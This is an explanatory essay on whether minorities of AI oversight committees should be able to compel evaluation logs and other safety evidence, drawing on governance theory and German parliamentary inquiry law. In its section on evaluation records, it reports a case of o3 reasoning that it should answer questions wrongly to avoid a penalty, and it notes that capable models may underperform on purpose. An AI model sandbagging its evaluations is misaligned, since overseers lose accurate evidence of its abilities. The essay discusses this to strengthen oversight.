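# Minority rights to compel evaluation evidence in AI safety oversight bodies

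## What a minority right to evidence is

A minority right to evidence is a rule that lets fewer than half the members of a board or committee require documents or an investigation, even over the majority's objection. Parliaments and company law have such rules. Companies that develop advanced AI models now have oversight bodies too, which are boards, committees or panels, inside or outside the company, that review its safety decisions. These bodies usually decide by majority and usually see what management or the chair gives them. It is an open question whether a few members, or one, should be able to demand the records behind that material.

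Suppose that a committee of five must approve a new model before its release. Management tells the members in a two-page summary that the model passed its safety tests. Two members ask for the test logs, but the other three think the summary is enough. Under majority rule, the request fails by three votes to two, and the committee decides on the release with only the summary. The three may have respectable reasons, such as trusting the staff who ran the tests or suspecting that their colleagues are stalling. But their vote also determines how much anyone on the committee will know when it votes on the release.

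A minority evidence right changes that one step. If the committee's rules set the threshold (the number of members needed to trigger the right) at two, the committee must get the logs. The release still needs three votes, and the three can approve it an hour after the logs arrive. *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices can put a case on the docket and ordinarily secure a full hearing, but five can dismiss it at any time. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) gave this family of rules its name. A submajority rule lets a minority make something happen, whereas a supermajority rule lets a minority block a change. Setting the threshold means weighing the risk of nuisance demands against the risk that nobody can ever use the right.

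### What the records contain

Evaluation evidence means the records behind a claim about a model's safety: test results, logs, settings, alerts from monitoring software and incident reports. The evaluation log matters most here. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into inputs (the instructions, tools and limits the model received), execution (each step it took, often with its written reasoning) and outputs (its final answer and how that answer was graded). They also want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision, because grading is a common source of error.

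An invented entry, loosely modelled on the records that real testing software keeps, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Break into a simulated company network, attempt 17 of 40 |
| Run status | Success (no technical fault) |
| Step limit | 30 |
| Monitor | Off |
| Step 29 | Model finds an administrator's password in a settings file |
| Step 30 | Model logs in to the main server; run ends at the step limit |
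| Score | 0 |
| Score history | Staff member lowered score from 0.5 to 0; reason: "no partial credit" |

Someone summarizing the run could truthfully write that the model did not complete the task, but the entry shows that it ran out of steps just after entering the main server. If the previous model had 100 steps for the same task, comparing the two scores means little, and only a reader with both sets of settings would notice. Because the monitor was off, the run doesn't show whether the company's safeguard would have caught the intrusion.

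The evidence a member receives may leave out earlier attempts at an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, maintains a testing framework called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Log Files* documentation, Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes or someone interrupts it, and a retry creates a new file without replacing the old one. A member who asks for "the log" may therefore get only the last clean run. Asking for every log file on the task would bring in the failures too. When someone edits a score through Inspect's editing function, Inspect also keeps the old value and has fields for the editor's name and reason.

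A model often passes a safety test by failing a task. It passes a hacking test, for example, when it cannot hack, so anything that lowers its score makes it look safer. Kirgis and colleagues list causes such as missing tools, faulty grading and refusals that graders count as inability. They also cite a case in which o3, an OpenAI model, wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. In their own case study, 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service test contained errors. When they dropped those tasks, the average score of 13 models (the share of tasks that a model gets right five times out of five) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The same kind of fault in a hacking test would hide a dangerous ability. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but the logs showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking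 company policy roughly four times as often.

The material includes more than logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies. Auditors would also get incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of how each company reached its decisions, and they could interview staff.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication cannot replace access to the underlying evidence. Companies use some models only internally, where outsiders cannot test them. They also withhold details that would help an attacker, often rightly. As systems grow more complex, their final outputs reveal less about how they were produced, and more capable models may underperform on purpose. Published material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened a bad result. Brundage and colleagues therefore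 propose confidential access for qualified auditors, with full reports for boards and redacted ones for the public. The same argument applies to members of an oversight body. They can accept the same duty of secrecy as an auditor, so a good reason for withholding a log from the public seldom justifies withholding it from them.

Control over the summary matters for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one arrangement in which the company wrote the summary of an outside evaluator's key findings and showed it to the evaluator before release to confirm the facts. In another, OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model.

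### What members can ask for

The easiest demand to meet is for records the oversight body already holds. The chair may have the full test report while the other members have only the summary. Sharing the report takes almost no work, and confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold it when every member has the same duty of secrecy.

Records that the company holds take more work, because staff have to find them, remove what the law protects and give the members a secure place to read. A single log file can run to several gigabytes, but members don't need to read all of it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend reading a sample, chosen either at random or by targeting attempts that barely passed or failed, tasks with erratic results, or a few turns on either side of a suspicious moment. Language models can screen the logs first.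 Kirgis and colleagues concede that this automated reading is imperfect and can become expensive on very long logs, but they say it costs far less than running further tests.

The number of attempts the members may see makes a large difference. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, offers a useful comparison. Its safety chapter, which the Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, commits signatories to give the EU's AI Office all relevant test results. They also commit to providing at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk. But if 2 of 40 attempts contain the troubling behaviour, five drawn at random will miss both about 76% of the time. The AI Office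 can ask for more, and a committee minority would need the same power.

Evidence that does not yet exist takes the most time and money to obtain. In the invented example, the monitor was off during attempt 17, so no alerts exist and somebody would have to run the test again. That takes computing time and skilled staff, and it may delay the release. An investigation also involves interviews and perhaps an outside assessor, an independent organisation with access to the company's models or records. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a limited outside audit of a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. A single repeated test should cost far less. Even so, a committee could reasonably let one member see existing records but require more members to sign a request for an inquiry.

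The boundary between old and new evidence also depends on how well the company keeps records. Signatories to the EU code commit to keeping documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. If a company doesn't keep such records, meeting a demand for them can require a new test.

### From demand to enforcement

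Any such right has to get through four steps: demand, order, production and enforcement. The two members begin with the demand, a written request that meets the threshold and names the records precisely enough to include the failed runs. Someone with authority over the company's staff, perhaps the chair, must then turn the request into an order. A right can easily fail at this step, because the three members will reject the order if it needs a vote, and a chair who controls the calendar can delay it until after the release. Control over agenda, timing, scope, staff and confidentiality (procedural control, for short) lets a majority or a chair defeat a right without refusing it. The remedy is to require that the order go out by a fixed date once enough members have signed, which leaves the chair no discretion.

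Production is the handing over of the evidence, and it can include less than was ordered. In Inspect, the header of a log file contains general information and total scores but not the individual attempts. Management could send 40 headers, call them log files, and tell the committee little more than it knew from the summary.

Enforcement begins when the company refuses the order or gives an answer like that one. It requires a referee, meaning a court or a neutral person who decides whether the company must comply. Brundage and colleagues want rapid independent mediation for disputes between auditors and companies. They add that an auditor should draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, which means treating the missing evidence as counting against the company. An auditor can publish that inference in its conclusion. Two members of a five-member committee can draw the same inference,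 but the other three can outvote them, so they depend on a referee more than an auditor does.

### Other powers that resemble it

Unlike a veto, a right to evidence does not let the two members stop the release. The difference is less clear if the release must wait until all the evidence is produced, because a determined minority could then delay a model for weeks by requesting more files. If the release does not have to wait at all, the logs may arrive too late to matter. Any rule has to compromise between the two, normally by setting a deadline.

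A written dissent records the two members' disagreement but gives them no information beyond the same two pages. A whistleblower, by contrast, already has the information and takes it to someone who can act on it. The EU code lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture. That may help an engineer who has read the logs, but it doesn't help a committee member who hasn't read them.

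The right most similar to a minority right to evidence is the individual member right, which each member can use without a vote or a co-signatory. It protects even a minority of one, but it also lets a single obsessive or hostile member burden the whole organisation, which is a reason to limit it to existing records.

### A majority that will not look and a management that will not hand over

In the example so far, the obstacle is the committee itself, because three of its five members do not want to look at the logs. Suppose instead that all five vote to see them, and management sends the same two-page summary again. A minority evidence right is useless here, since a unanimous committee already has whatever authority the rules give it. The committee needs the company to have a duty to answer, and a referee to enforce that duty. Lowering the number of votes needed to request the logs can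 help only if the company would hand them over after a unanimous vote.

A company's promise to answer every request from its oversight body does not help two members who want evidence if the body never makes a request. The EU code commits signatories to ensuring that people responsible for managing risk have appropriate access to information, but its measures on responsibilities and resources contain no rule on how an oversight body decides to request records, or on whether a minority of its members can request them.

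In practice the two obstacles can merge. Managers may sit on the committee, or may have helped choose the three. The majority may also vote for the request and then accept an inadequate answer. The dispute is then about who decides whether production is complete. If the majority decides, the minority's right ends as soon as management sends anything.

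## Theory: why a majority might bind itself

Legislatures and courts have adopted rules that let a minority decide, even though three members who can already refuse a request seem to gain nothing by letting two colleagues overrule them. Vermeule disputes three common assumptions about these rules: that they barely exist, have no merits, and cannot last because the majority will undo whatever the minority decides.

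His examples show that these rules exist in several settings. One fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can force a roll-call vote, which puts each member's vote on record. Sixteen senators can file a petition to end a debate. Elsewhere, a set share of voters can put a question on the ballot, and a minority of members can call an international organisation into emergency session. In each case, the minority starts a process that others finish.

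Vermeule defends such rules because they promote accountability. A roll-call vote doesn't change who wins, but it stops the winners from hiding how they voted, and he argues that this can benefit the whole institution. Requiring evidence has much the same effect. Once the committee has the logs, the three members in the majority can't later say they had no way of knowing what the model did.

A harder problem is that the majority can reverse a minority's decision. If two of five members could approve a model, the other three could withdraw the approval the next day. Vermeule answers that other rules and norms can protect the minority's decision, or that an institution can keep submajority rules for decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse, such as releasing information to the public. A committee that reads logs in confidence releases far less information, but a later vote cannot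 undo what its members have learned. A minority rule therefore suits a decision to inquire better than a final decision. Max Weber made a related argument about the German parliament during the First World War. The rule must also forbid the majority from cancelling an order for evidence before the files arrive.

Such rules are also hard to defend politically. Vermeule, in *The Moral Force of Majority Rule*, observes that people find majority voting natural and simple, while the case for any other rule takes explaining. In January 2006, 42 US senators voted against confirming Samuel Alito to the Supreme Court. They could have blocked him by refusing to end the debate, but did not. Vermeule attributes this partly to pressure for a straightforward vote and partly to an implicit threat that the majority would amend or ignore the rule. Three members of a safety committee could likewise call two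 colleagues' demand for evidence obstruction, or repeal the right to make it if a simple majority is enough to do so.

Vermeule suggests looking for substitutes that provoke less resentment. One is the absolute majority rule, which requires a majority of all members, not just of the votes cast, so an abstention counts as a no. A five-member safety committee could apply this rule to refusals, so that a request for logs goes ahead unless three members vote to refuse it. The request would then succeed on a two-to-two vote with one abstention, but three members determined to refuse it could still block it.

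### How the threshold changes what a committee catches

Vermeule also gives an argument for majority rule on questions that have a right answer. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote gives the best chance of finding that answer if voters are on average at least slightly better than random guessers. Members looking for a hidden fault may not meet this condition, because a two-page summary offers few clues and each reader may be more likely to miss a real problem than to see it.

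Suppose that each of five members notices a real problem with probability 0.3, raises a false alarm about a sound model with probability 0.05, and judges independently of the others. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least k of the five ask for the logs is

P(at least k) = Σ C(5, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = 5,

where p is the chance that any one member asks and C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of five. For a threshold of two, subtraction is quicker. When the problem is real, the chance that nobody notices is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The chance that exactly one member notices is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.36. That leaves 0.47 for two or more. The last two columns of the table apply the results to 100 releases, of which 10 have a real problem.

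| Threshold | Chance of a demand if the problem is real | Chance of a demand if the model is sound | Real problems that lead to a demand | Needless demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 83% | 23% | 8.3 of 10 | 20.4 |
| Two members | 47% | 2.3% | 4.7 of 10 | 2.0 |
| Three members (majority) | 16% | 0.1% | 1.6 of 10 | 0.1 |

Under majority rule, the committee asks for the logs in only 16% of the cases where something is wrong. A single member working alone would ask in 30% of them. Adding members lowers the rate further, to about 10% for a committee of nine with a majority of five. Majority voting filters out false alarms very well, but also most of the true ones.

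Lowering the threshold from three members to two brings in about three more real problems and two more needless demands. Lowering it from two to one brings in another 3.6 problems but also 18 needless demands, or about five for each additional problem. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the members request. Five needless requests for existing log files might take a few days of staff time. Five needless outside audits would cost $1.5 million even at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, so a threshold of one makes sense only for existing records.

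The same arithmetic gives members of today's majority a reason to accept the rule. Any of them may be the one who notices the next problem. There is then a 76% chance that at least one of the other four has noticed it too, but only a 35% chance that at least two have.

### Shared sources and tactical members

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because all five members read the same summary. Suppose that half the time the summary omits the problem entirely, so no member notices it. In the other half, each member notices with probability 0.6, so each still notices 30% of real problems overall. A real problem now leads to a demand 49%, 46% and 34% of the time at thresholds of one, two and three. Majority rule does better than it did under independence, and lowering the threshold from two members to one adds only three percentage points.

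No threshold can raise the figure above 50%, because whoever wrote the summary has already determined the outcome in half the cases. If all five members always reacted alike, the threshold would make no difference. A low threshold helps most when members know different things, for instance because one has worked in computer security or talks regularly to the engineers. When they all depend on one document, routinely checking some of the logs, even when no one is suspicious, would help more than lowering the threshold.

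Members may also act tactically. If one member opposes every release and signs every demand, only one of the other four has to sign to meet a threshold of two. A demand then follows in 76% of cases where the model has a real problem and 19% of cases where it is sound, close to the results for a threshold of one. A committee that expects a permanent objector has some reason to set the threshold one higher.

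Other members may keep quiet about a suspicion to stay on good terms with management or because they hope a colleague will raise it. If members who notice a problem sign only half the time, a threshold of two produces a demand in 16% of cases, no better than majority rule among members who always speak up. The formula also does not account for members talking to each other. A member who has noticed a problem can show it to a colleague who has not, so a second signature is easier to get than the table implies.

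### Whether silence gives the company away

A right to evidence would matter less if companies had good reason to hand it over without being asked. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described such a reason: when a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it, buyers treat silence as bad news, so the seller has a reason to disclose. Milgrom calls these situations persuasion games in his 2008 survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*.

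Suppose a company takes a safety test scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. The company can withhold its score but cannot forge it. If companies never revealed their scores, a committee would assume the average, 50, so any company that scored above 50 would gain by revealing its score. The committee would then assume that a silent company scored between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so companies above 25 would reveal their scores too. The reasoning repeats until only a company that scored 0 has nothing to gain by revealing its score.

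The argument assumes that the company can prove its score at little expense, that the committee interprets the evidence as the company does, and that the committee knows there is a score to reveal. It is reasonable to assume that test logs can prove a score. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, likewise assumed that managers can prove what they know, noting that they learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets, which someone else could check.

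The last condition is much less likely to hold. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can appear to have none by staying silent.

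In the safety example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the company never ran the test. Companies now reveal scores above 33 and hide lower ones, so half of all companies are silent. Half of the silent companies have no score, and the committee expects that their models would average 50. The rest have scores between 0 and 33, averaging about 17. The committee therefore expects a silent company's model to score about 33, and a company with a lower score does better by hiding it. In general, if q is the probability that no test exists, the cutoff is 100 × √q / (1 + √q). Even when q is only 1%, companies hide scores below 9, which are the ones the committee most needs to see.

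A committee that doesn't know which tests the staff ran is in this position. If the summary leaves out hacking, members can't tell whether nobody tested for it or the result was bad. A company can also run a test three times and report only the best result. If scores vary only by chance, that result will average 75, when a single run would average 50.

A minority may therefore benefit most from demanding a complete list of tests, including repeated and abandoned runs. Such a list is short and contains no results. If members can trust the list, they can again treat silence about a listed test as a sign that the result was unfavorable.

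Even so, the incentive to disclose depends on somebody acting on the bad news that silence implies. Buyers do this by paying less. But a committee of five decides by majority, so if three members will approve the release whatever the summary leaves out, the suspicions of the other two have no consequences for the company. The company then has no incentive to disclose in the very situation a minority right is meant for.

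### The objection from candour

The disclosure models assume that the company wants to look as good as it can, but a chief executive may care more about staying in control. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) starts from that possibility and concludes that a chief executive who expects tougher monitoring may tell the board less, which is a problem for anyone who wants stricter oversight.

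In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive likes advice because it makes the firm more valuable without taking decisions away, but dislikes monitoring because the board may impose a project of its own. The board does both jobs better when it is well informed, and it depends largely on the chief executive for information.

Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chief executive then learns which group of projects is worth considering and decides whether to tell the board. Directors have time to investigate only one group, so they learn nothing useful unless they already know which one matters or the chief executive tells them. Next the board decides how hard to monitor. More independent boards monitor harder because they find it easier to oppose the chief executive. If monitoring succeeds, the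 board picks the project. Otherwise the chief executive picks it after hearing the board's advice.

The chief executive shares the information if

V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v).

V is the expected error (strictly, a variance) in choosing a project without advice, and v is the smaller error that remains with advice. I is the board's independence, and b is the value the chief executive places on control. The left side is the gain from better advice. On the right, I × v is the extra monitoring that sharing causes, and b − v is the chief executive's net loss from that monitoring, which reduces control but leads to a better-informed decision.

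At the largest conflict of interest that Adams and Ferreira allow, V is 1/12 and v is 1/36. If b is below about 2, the chief executive tells even a fully independent board everything. If b is 4, the chief executive confides only in boards with independence up to about 0.5 and tells more independent boards nothing. If b is 8, that limit drops to about 0.25. Shareholders can therefore do best with a less independent board than they would otherwise want.

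A minority evidence right could push a committee past this limit without any change in its membership. Lowering the threshold from three of five members to two means that the second most demanding member, rather than the third, determines how hard the committee looks. A chief executive who used to mention early worries to a sympathetic committee must now expect one or two members to respond to each by demanding logs, and may stop mentioning them. All five members then lose the warnings, including the three who never wanted the logs. The most valuable warning may be an engineer's unease about a behaviour that nobody has yet designed a test for, and the logs would not contain it. If the committee can also halt a release, the chief executive has even more reason to be guarded.

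Defenders of the right can reply that records depend less on goodwill than advice does. Engineers need test logs for their own work, so the logs exist whatever the chief executive thinks of the committee. A duty to produce them removes the choice on which the model depends. Adams and Ferreira themselves expect rules such as those in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial statements, to narrow the gap between what managers and directors know. They also say that greater independence may benefit shareholders if disclosure also improves, but that independence without better access to information is not enough to improve governance.

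Separating advice from monitoring would also protect candour. Adams and Ferreira model a two-tier system such as Germany's, with the management board as adviser and the supervisory board as monitor. In their model, the chief executive always confides in the management board, provided that it passes nothing on. A safety committee that gives little advice similarly has little candour to lose. But a chief executive who values control highly volunteers nothing to the supervisory board, so a similar safety committee would depend heavily on the records it can compel.

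The reply is weakest for evidence that nobody has created. Managers who expect demands can run fewer tests or discuss bad results by telephone. Members may also not know what to ask for. Adams and Ferreira consider letting the board punish a chief executive who withholds information, but they rule this out by assumption because directors spend limited time at the firm and may not know what they need. They add that punishing silence would not be worthwhile if the chief executive often had nothing to report. Dye's model has the same difficulty. A list of tests solves only part of it, because the list omits risks that nobody thought to test. Members also need staff to explain the files, and a grudging explanation of a very large log may be less useful than a frank conversation.

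It therefore matters a great deal how much candour a committee would lose. If managers share less and each member's chance of noticing a real problem falls from 0.3 to 0.2, a threshold of two still leads to a demand in 26% of cases, compared with 16% under majority rule with full candour. The chance would have to fall to about 0.15 before the advantage disappeared. This comparison leaves out the value of the lost advice, which could be large. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards, so most of the evidence has to come from boards' visible actions.

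## Court rulings on the German parliament's inquiry minority

Parliaments leave better records of such disputes than company boards do, because their members argue in public and sometimes go to court. Germany has the most developed example. One quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, which investigates one matter and can summon witnesses and documents. One quarter of that committee can then demand particular evidence. The constitution guarantees the first right, a 2001 statute spells out the second, and judges have repeatedly had to decide how far a majority may restrict them. Röben (2002), in *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, describes the constitutional article as one of the most litigated provisions on German institutions and sees no equivalent to its minority right in other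 European parliamentary systems.

The sociologist Max Weber proposed that a parliamentary minority should be able to call for a committee of inquiry under the German Empire, when parliament did not choose the government. He thought that the executive drew its power from information that members of parliament lacked, and that they should have full access to it through committees that could take evidence. The case for a minority right became stronger once governments depended on a parliamentary majority. That majority has little reason to expose its own ministers, so an inquiry is now mainly a tool of the opposition.

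The Weimar Constitution of 1919 adopted Weber's idea. Under Article 34, one fifth of the members could demand an inquiry, and the same share could demand that the committee take specific evidence. The drafters of the Basic Law, the West German constitution of 1949, kept the right to an inquiry in Article 44 but raised the threshold to one quarter, because radical parties had abused inquiries in the Weimar years. They also dropped the words about specific evidence, and their records do not explain why. Cancik (2017), in *„Effektive Opposition“ im Parlament*, quotes the liberal politician Thomas Dehler as saying in 1948 that a quarter or a fifth made no difference. After the 2013 election, the opposition held more than a fifth of the seats but less than a quarter, so the higher threshold kept it from demanding an inquiry on its own.

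### The minority's share in running an inquiry

Without the missing words, a quarter of the Bundestag could arguably force it to open an inquiry and then lose every vote about what to examine. The Federal Constitutional Court had already dealt with related tactics. In a case from Schleswig-Holstein, it stopped a majority from adding topics to a minority's inquiry to slow and divert it. In a later dispute, over plutonium bought by the foreign intelligence service, the judges refused to issue an urgent order but hinted strongly that the committee should take the evidence the minority wanted. The parties then settled.

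The Court ruled on the point on 8 April 2002, in a case about party donations. Unreported donations had embarrassed the Christian Democrats, who had just lost power, and later the Social Democrats, who had replaced them. Unusually, it was the majority, now made up of Social Democrats and Greens, that set up the inquiry. Its 15-member committee had a mandate that eventually covered irregular finances in any party. The Christian Democrats on the committee then asked it to hear Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat, about an alleged deal with the Minol corporation, and to take evidence about the Social Democrats' property and publishing interests. The majority refused, claiming that none of this fell within the mandate.

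According to Röben, the Court held that the conflict between majority and minority continues after the committee starts work, so the minority's protection must continue too. A minority large enough to force an inquiry has as strong a claim as the majority to shape the taking of evidence, even if it voted against the inquiry. Without that claim, a minority that voted against the inquiry would have to set up a rival committee, and the two would question the same witnesses and compete for the same files.

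The majority must therefore accept a minority's motion for evidence unless it can give an intelligible reason for rejecting it. Having more votes is not such a reason. The majority may reject a motion that is unlawful, falls outside the mandate, serves only to delay the inquiry or plainly abuses the minority's right. If the minority sues, the judges review only whether the majority's reasons are reasonable and allow it some latitude in interpreting the mandate. The majority also decides the order in which the committee takes evidence and when the inquiry ends, but it must give the minority's requests adequate consideration.

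Under this test, the Court upheld the refusal to hear Schröder because the minority had not justified that motion well enough. But it overturned the blanket rejection of the motions about the Social Democrats' finances. The case took no more than six months from filing to decision. The Court accepted the members only as a group representing the parliamentary minority, so they could not have brought the case individually.

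### Who decides what under the 2001 Act

The Committees of Inquiry Act (PUAG) became law in June 2001, after the donations committee had begun work under older draft rules. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, later examined the Act's minority rights in *BGH 3 ARs 23/10* (2010).

A committee normally decides by a majority of the votes cast, and a tie defeats a motion. Under the main exception, in Section 17, the committee must take a piece of evidence if at least a quarter of its members move for it, unless doing so is inadmissible or the committee cannot obtain the evidence even with the Act's means of compulsion. A motion outside the committee's mandate would be inadmissible, for example. The majority cannot refuse because it finds the evidence uninteresting or thinks it has heard enough. An investigating judge of the same court confirmed in *BGH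 (Ermittlungsrichter) ARs 1/2009* (2009) that only a group of at least a quarter of the members can bind the majority in this way. The majority can vote down a motion from a smaller group.

A quarter of the committee's members can move to take evidence, but the full committee must vote to order it, and the majority has a duty to let the motion pass. If the majority votes no, a quarter of the members can apply to the investigating judge, who decides whether the refusal was lawful. The judge does not issue the order in the committee's place, a point the Bundesgerichtshof addressed again in *BGH 3 ARs 10/18* (2019), so the committee has to vote a second time.

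The Act divides the other decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who controls it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take a piece of evidence | One quarter of the committee, subject to the two exceptions | 17(2) |
| The order in which witnesses appear | The majority; if a quarter objects, the Bundestag's rules on the order of speeches apply | 17(3) |
| Whether to confront witnesses with each other | The majority | 24(2) |
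| Whether to disallow a question to a witness | Two thirds of the members present | 25(1) |
| Whether to detain a witness who refuses to testify without a legal ground | The investigating judge, at the request of a quarter | 27(2) |
| Whether to seize documents | The investigating judge, at the request of a quarter | 29(3) |

Section 18 sets out a separate procedure for government files. If the government refuses to hand them over, it must give the committee written reasons, and the dispute then goes to the Federal Constitutional Court. In its *Order of 13 October 2016*, the court explained that only reasons based on the constitution can justify such a refusal. Besides giving written reasons, the government may sometimes have to describe what it is withholding, meet the committee to discuss its position and reconsider if the committee insists.

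German law sends both kinds of dispute to judges outside the committee. The investigating judge handles cases where the committee's majority refuses to seek evidence, and the Constitutional Court handles cases where the executive refuses to hand it over.

### Kunduz: control over how the committee takes evidence

On the night of 3 September 2009, a German commander in Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in an air strike that killed many people around two hijacked fuel tankers stuck on a sandbank. The Bundestag's defence committee opened an inquiry into the strike and into what the government had known and told the public about it. Three central witnesses contradicted each other: defence minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, retired general Wolfgang Schneiderhan and former state secretary Peter Wichert. The opposition wanted to question them together, so that each would have to answer the others directly.

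In June 2010 the committee rejected the motion by 18 votes to 15. The majority said a confrontation would add nothing to the facts and that the opposition only wanted a spectacle at Guttenberg's expense. The opposition replied that no other method could show which account was true. It applied to the Bundesgerichtshof, which ruled against it on 17 August 2010.

The court accepted that a quarter of the committee can compel evidence, but held that the opposition's motion was a question of procedure, because all three witnesses had already testified and the motion asked only to hear them again in a confrontation. Section 24 allows a confrontation when the inquiry calls for one but does not require it, so the majority decides, and no judge can review its decision. The court also rejected the broader argument that the minority's equal claim to shape an inquiry should prevail wherever the Act has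 no rule, holding that majority rule applies unless the constitution or the Act makes an exception.

The judges thought the minority had lost little. Its members had put the other witnesses' testimony to Guttenberg when he appeared alone, and they could still point out the contradictions to the press, publish the majority's reasons for refusing and write a dissent to the final report. None of these steps, however, would have obtained an answer from the witnesses. Fifteen members, almost half of those voting, could call every witness but could not choose the method they considered most likely to show who was wrong. Yet if a quarter of the members could control every such choice, the majority could hardly run an inquiry.

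### An opposition smaller than a quarter

In all these cases, the minority was large enough to use the right, but after the 2013 election it was too small. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had formed a coalition, and the two opposition parties, Die Linke (the Left) and the Greens, held only 127 of 630 seats, 31 short of the 158 needed to force an inquiry. Under Weimar's threshold of one fifth, they would have needed only 126.

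The coalition offered a temporary change to the rules of procedure, which the Bundestag adopted in April 2014. Until the next election, 120 members could use certain minority rights in the full chamber, and in committees the opposition members could use such rights by acting together. Die Linke wanted firmer protection, in the constitution or at least in statute, and sued when the Bundestag rejected its bills.

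In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 May 2016*, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the opposition group that brought the case. The court agreed that the constitution protects effective opposition, and that an opposition should not have to depend on the majority's goodwill to oversee the government. But it found no duty to create special rights for opposition parties. The Basic Law gives minority rights to any group of members that reaches the required number, whichever parties they belong to.

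The Court went further and held that exclusive opposition rights would violate the equality of members. Members of the governing parties also have a duty to oversee the government, even if they rarely oppose it openly. Because they could, ministers must defend their policies to their own parties. Special rights for the opposition would suggest to these members that oversight was not really their job.

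Lowering the threshold for everyone would have avoided that objection, but the Court refused to do so by interpretation. The drafters had chosen one quarter deliberately, and large coalitions had been possible since the first Bundestag. The judges conceded that the threshold might conflict with the principle of effective opposition, but considered themselves bound by the text.

This left the opposition dependent on a rule that the majority could repeal. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that the Bundestag can change its rules of procedure at any time, and that nobody can enforce a right before the Court if it exists only in those rules. The temporary rule was a real concession because it let a smaller minority make demands, but the threshold for enforcing them stayed the same.

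The Court also explained why losing the right matters even when nobody was planning an inquiry. It accepted that a government facing a possible inquiry may disclose more to avoid one. A right can therefore have an effect without anyone using it, and a count of inquiries would not measure that effect.

The election of February 2025 showed that a threshold that counts members protects an opposition only if enough of them will sign the same request. The Bundestag again has 630 seats, so an inquiry again requires 158 members. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats again formed the government, but this time the opposition parties won 302 seats, nearly twice the number needed. The far-right AfD won 152, six too few to act alone. The Greens won 85 and Die Linke 64, for a total of 149, nine too few. The Greens and Die Linke refuse to work with the AfD, so neither side can force an inquiry unless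 members of the governing parties join in.

### The lists that the members never saw

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. The following March, the Bundestag set up a committee to investigate, with the support of all parties. Two of its eight members, exactly one quarter, came from the small opposition.

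The committee learned that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had searched data from an internet hub using search terms, called selectors, supplied by the NSA. The committee asked for the lists of selectors, which could show whether the Americans had used German help to spy on Germans and on European governments. The government asked the United States for consent to hand over the lists and refused the committee's request when it did not get it.

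Instead, the government proposed that an independent expert read the lists and report to the committee, and the committee's majority accepted this special investigator. The committee drew up questions, and the expert's report gave statistics on the selectors and described the types of target, such as EU institutions and German embassies, without naming the people and organisations concerned. The opposition sued for access to the lists.

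The Federal Constitutional Court first held that the two committee members could not bring the case, although they made up a quarter of the committee. It read section 18 as allowing a committee minority to sue the government only if it represents a quarter of the whole Bundestag, because Article 44 gives the constitutional right to that larger minority. The temporary rule for 120 members did not give them standing, since rules of procedure cannot create constitutional rights. The case went ahead only because the two opposition parties' parliamentary groups could sue separately on behalf of the Bundestag.

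On the substance, the Court first agreed with the opposition on several points. The committee's right to evidence covered the lists in principle. A promise to a foreign government could not by itself override that right, because international obligations rank below the constitution. Secrecy alone could not override it either, because the Bundestag has its own confidentiality rules, backed by criminal penalties, and shares responsibility for the country's security with the government. The special investigator's report did not satisfy the committee's right, because the investigator was not acting as an arm of the committee.

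The opposition still lost, because the Court gave greater weight to the government's ability to work with foreign intelligence services. Under the "third party rule", a service that receives information may not pass it on without the supplying service's consent. The United States regarded the committee as a third party and had announced consequences if Germany released the lists. The government predicted that releasing them would harm cooperation. Judges review such predictions about foreign relations only to a limited extent, and the Court found this one reasonable. It added that the committee had received much other information, including the expert's report, and that the names of individual targets were mainly of general political interest and not essential to oversight.

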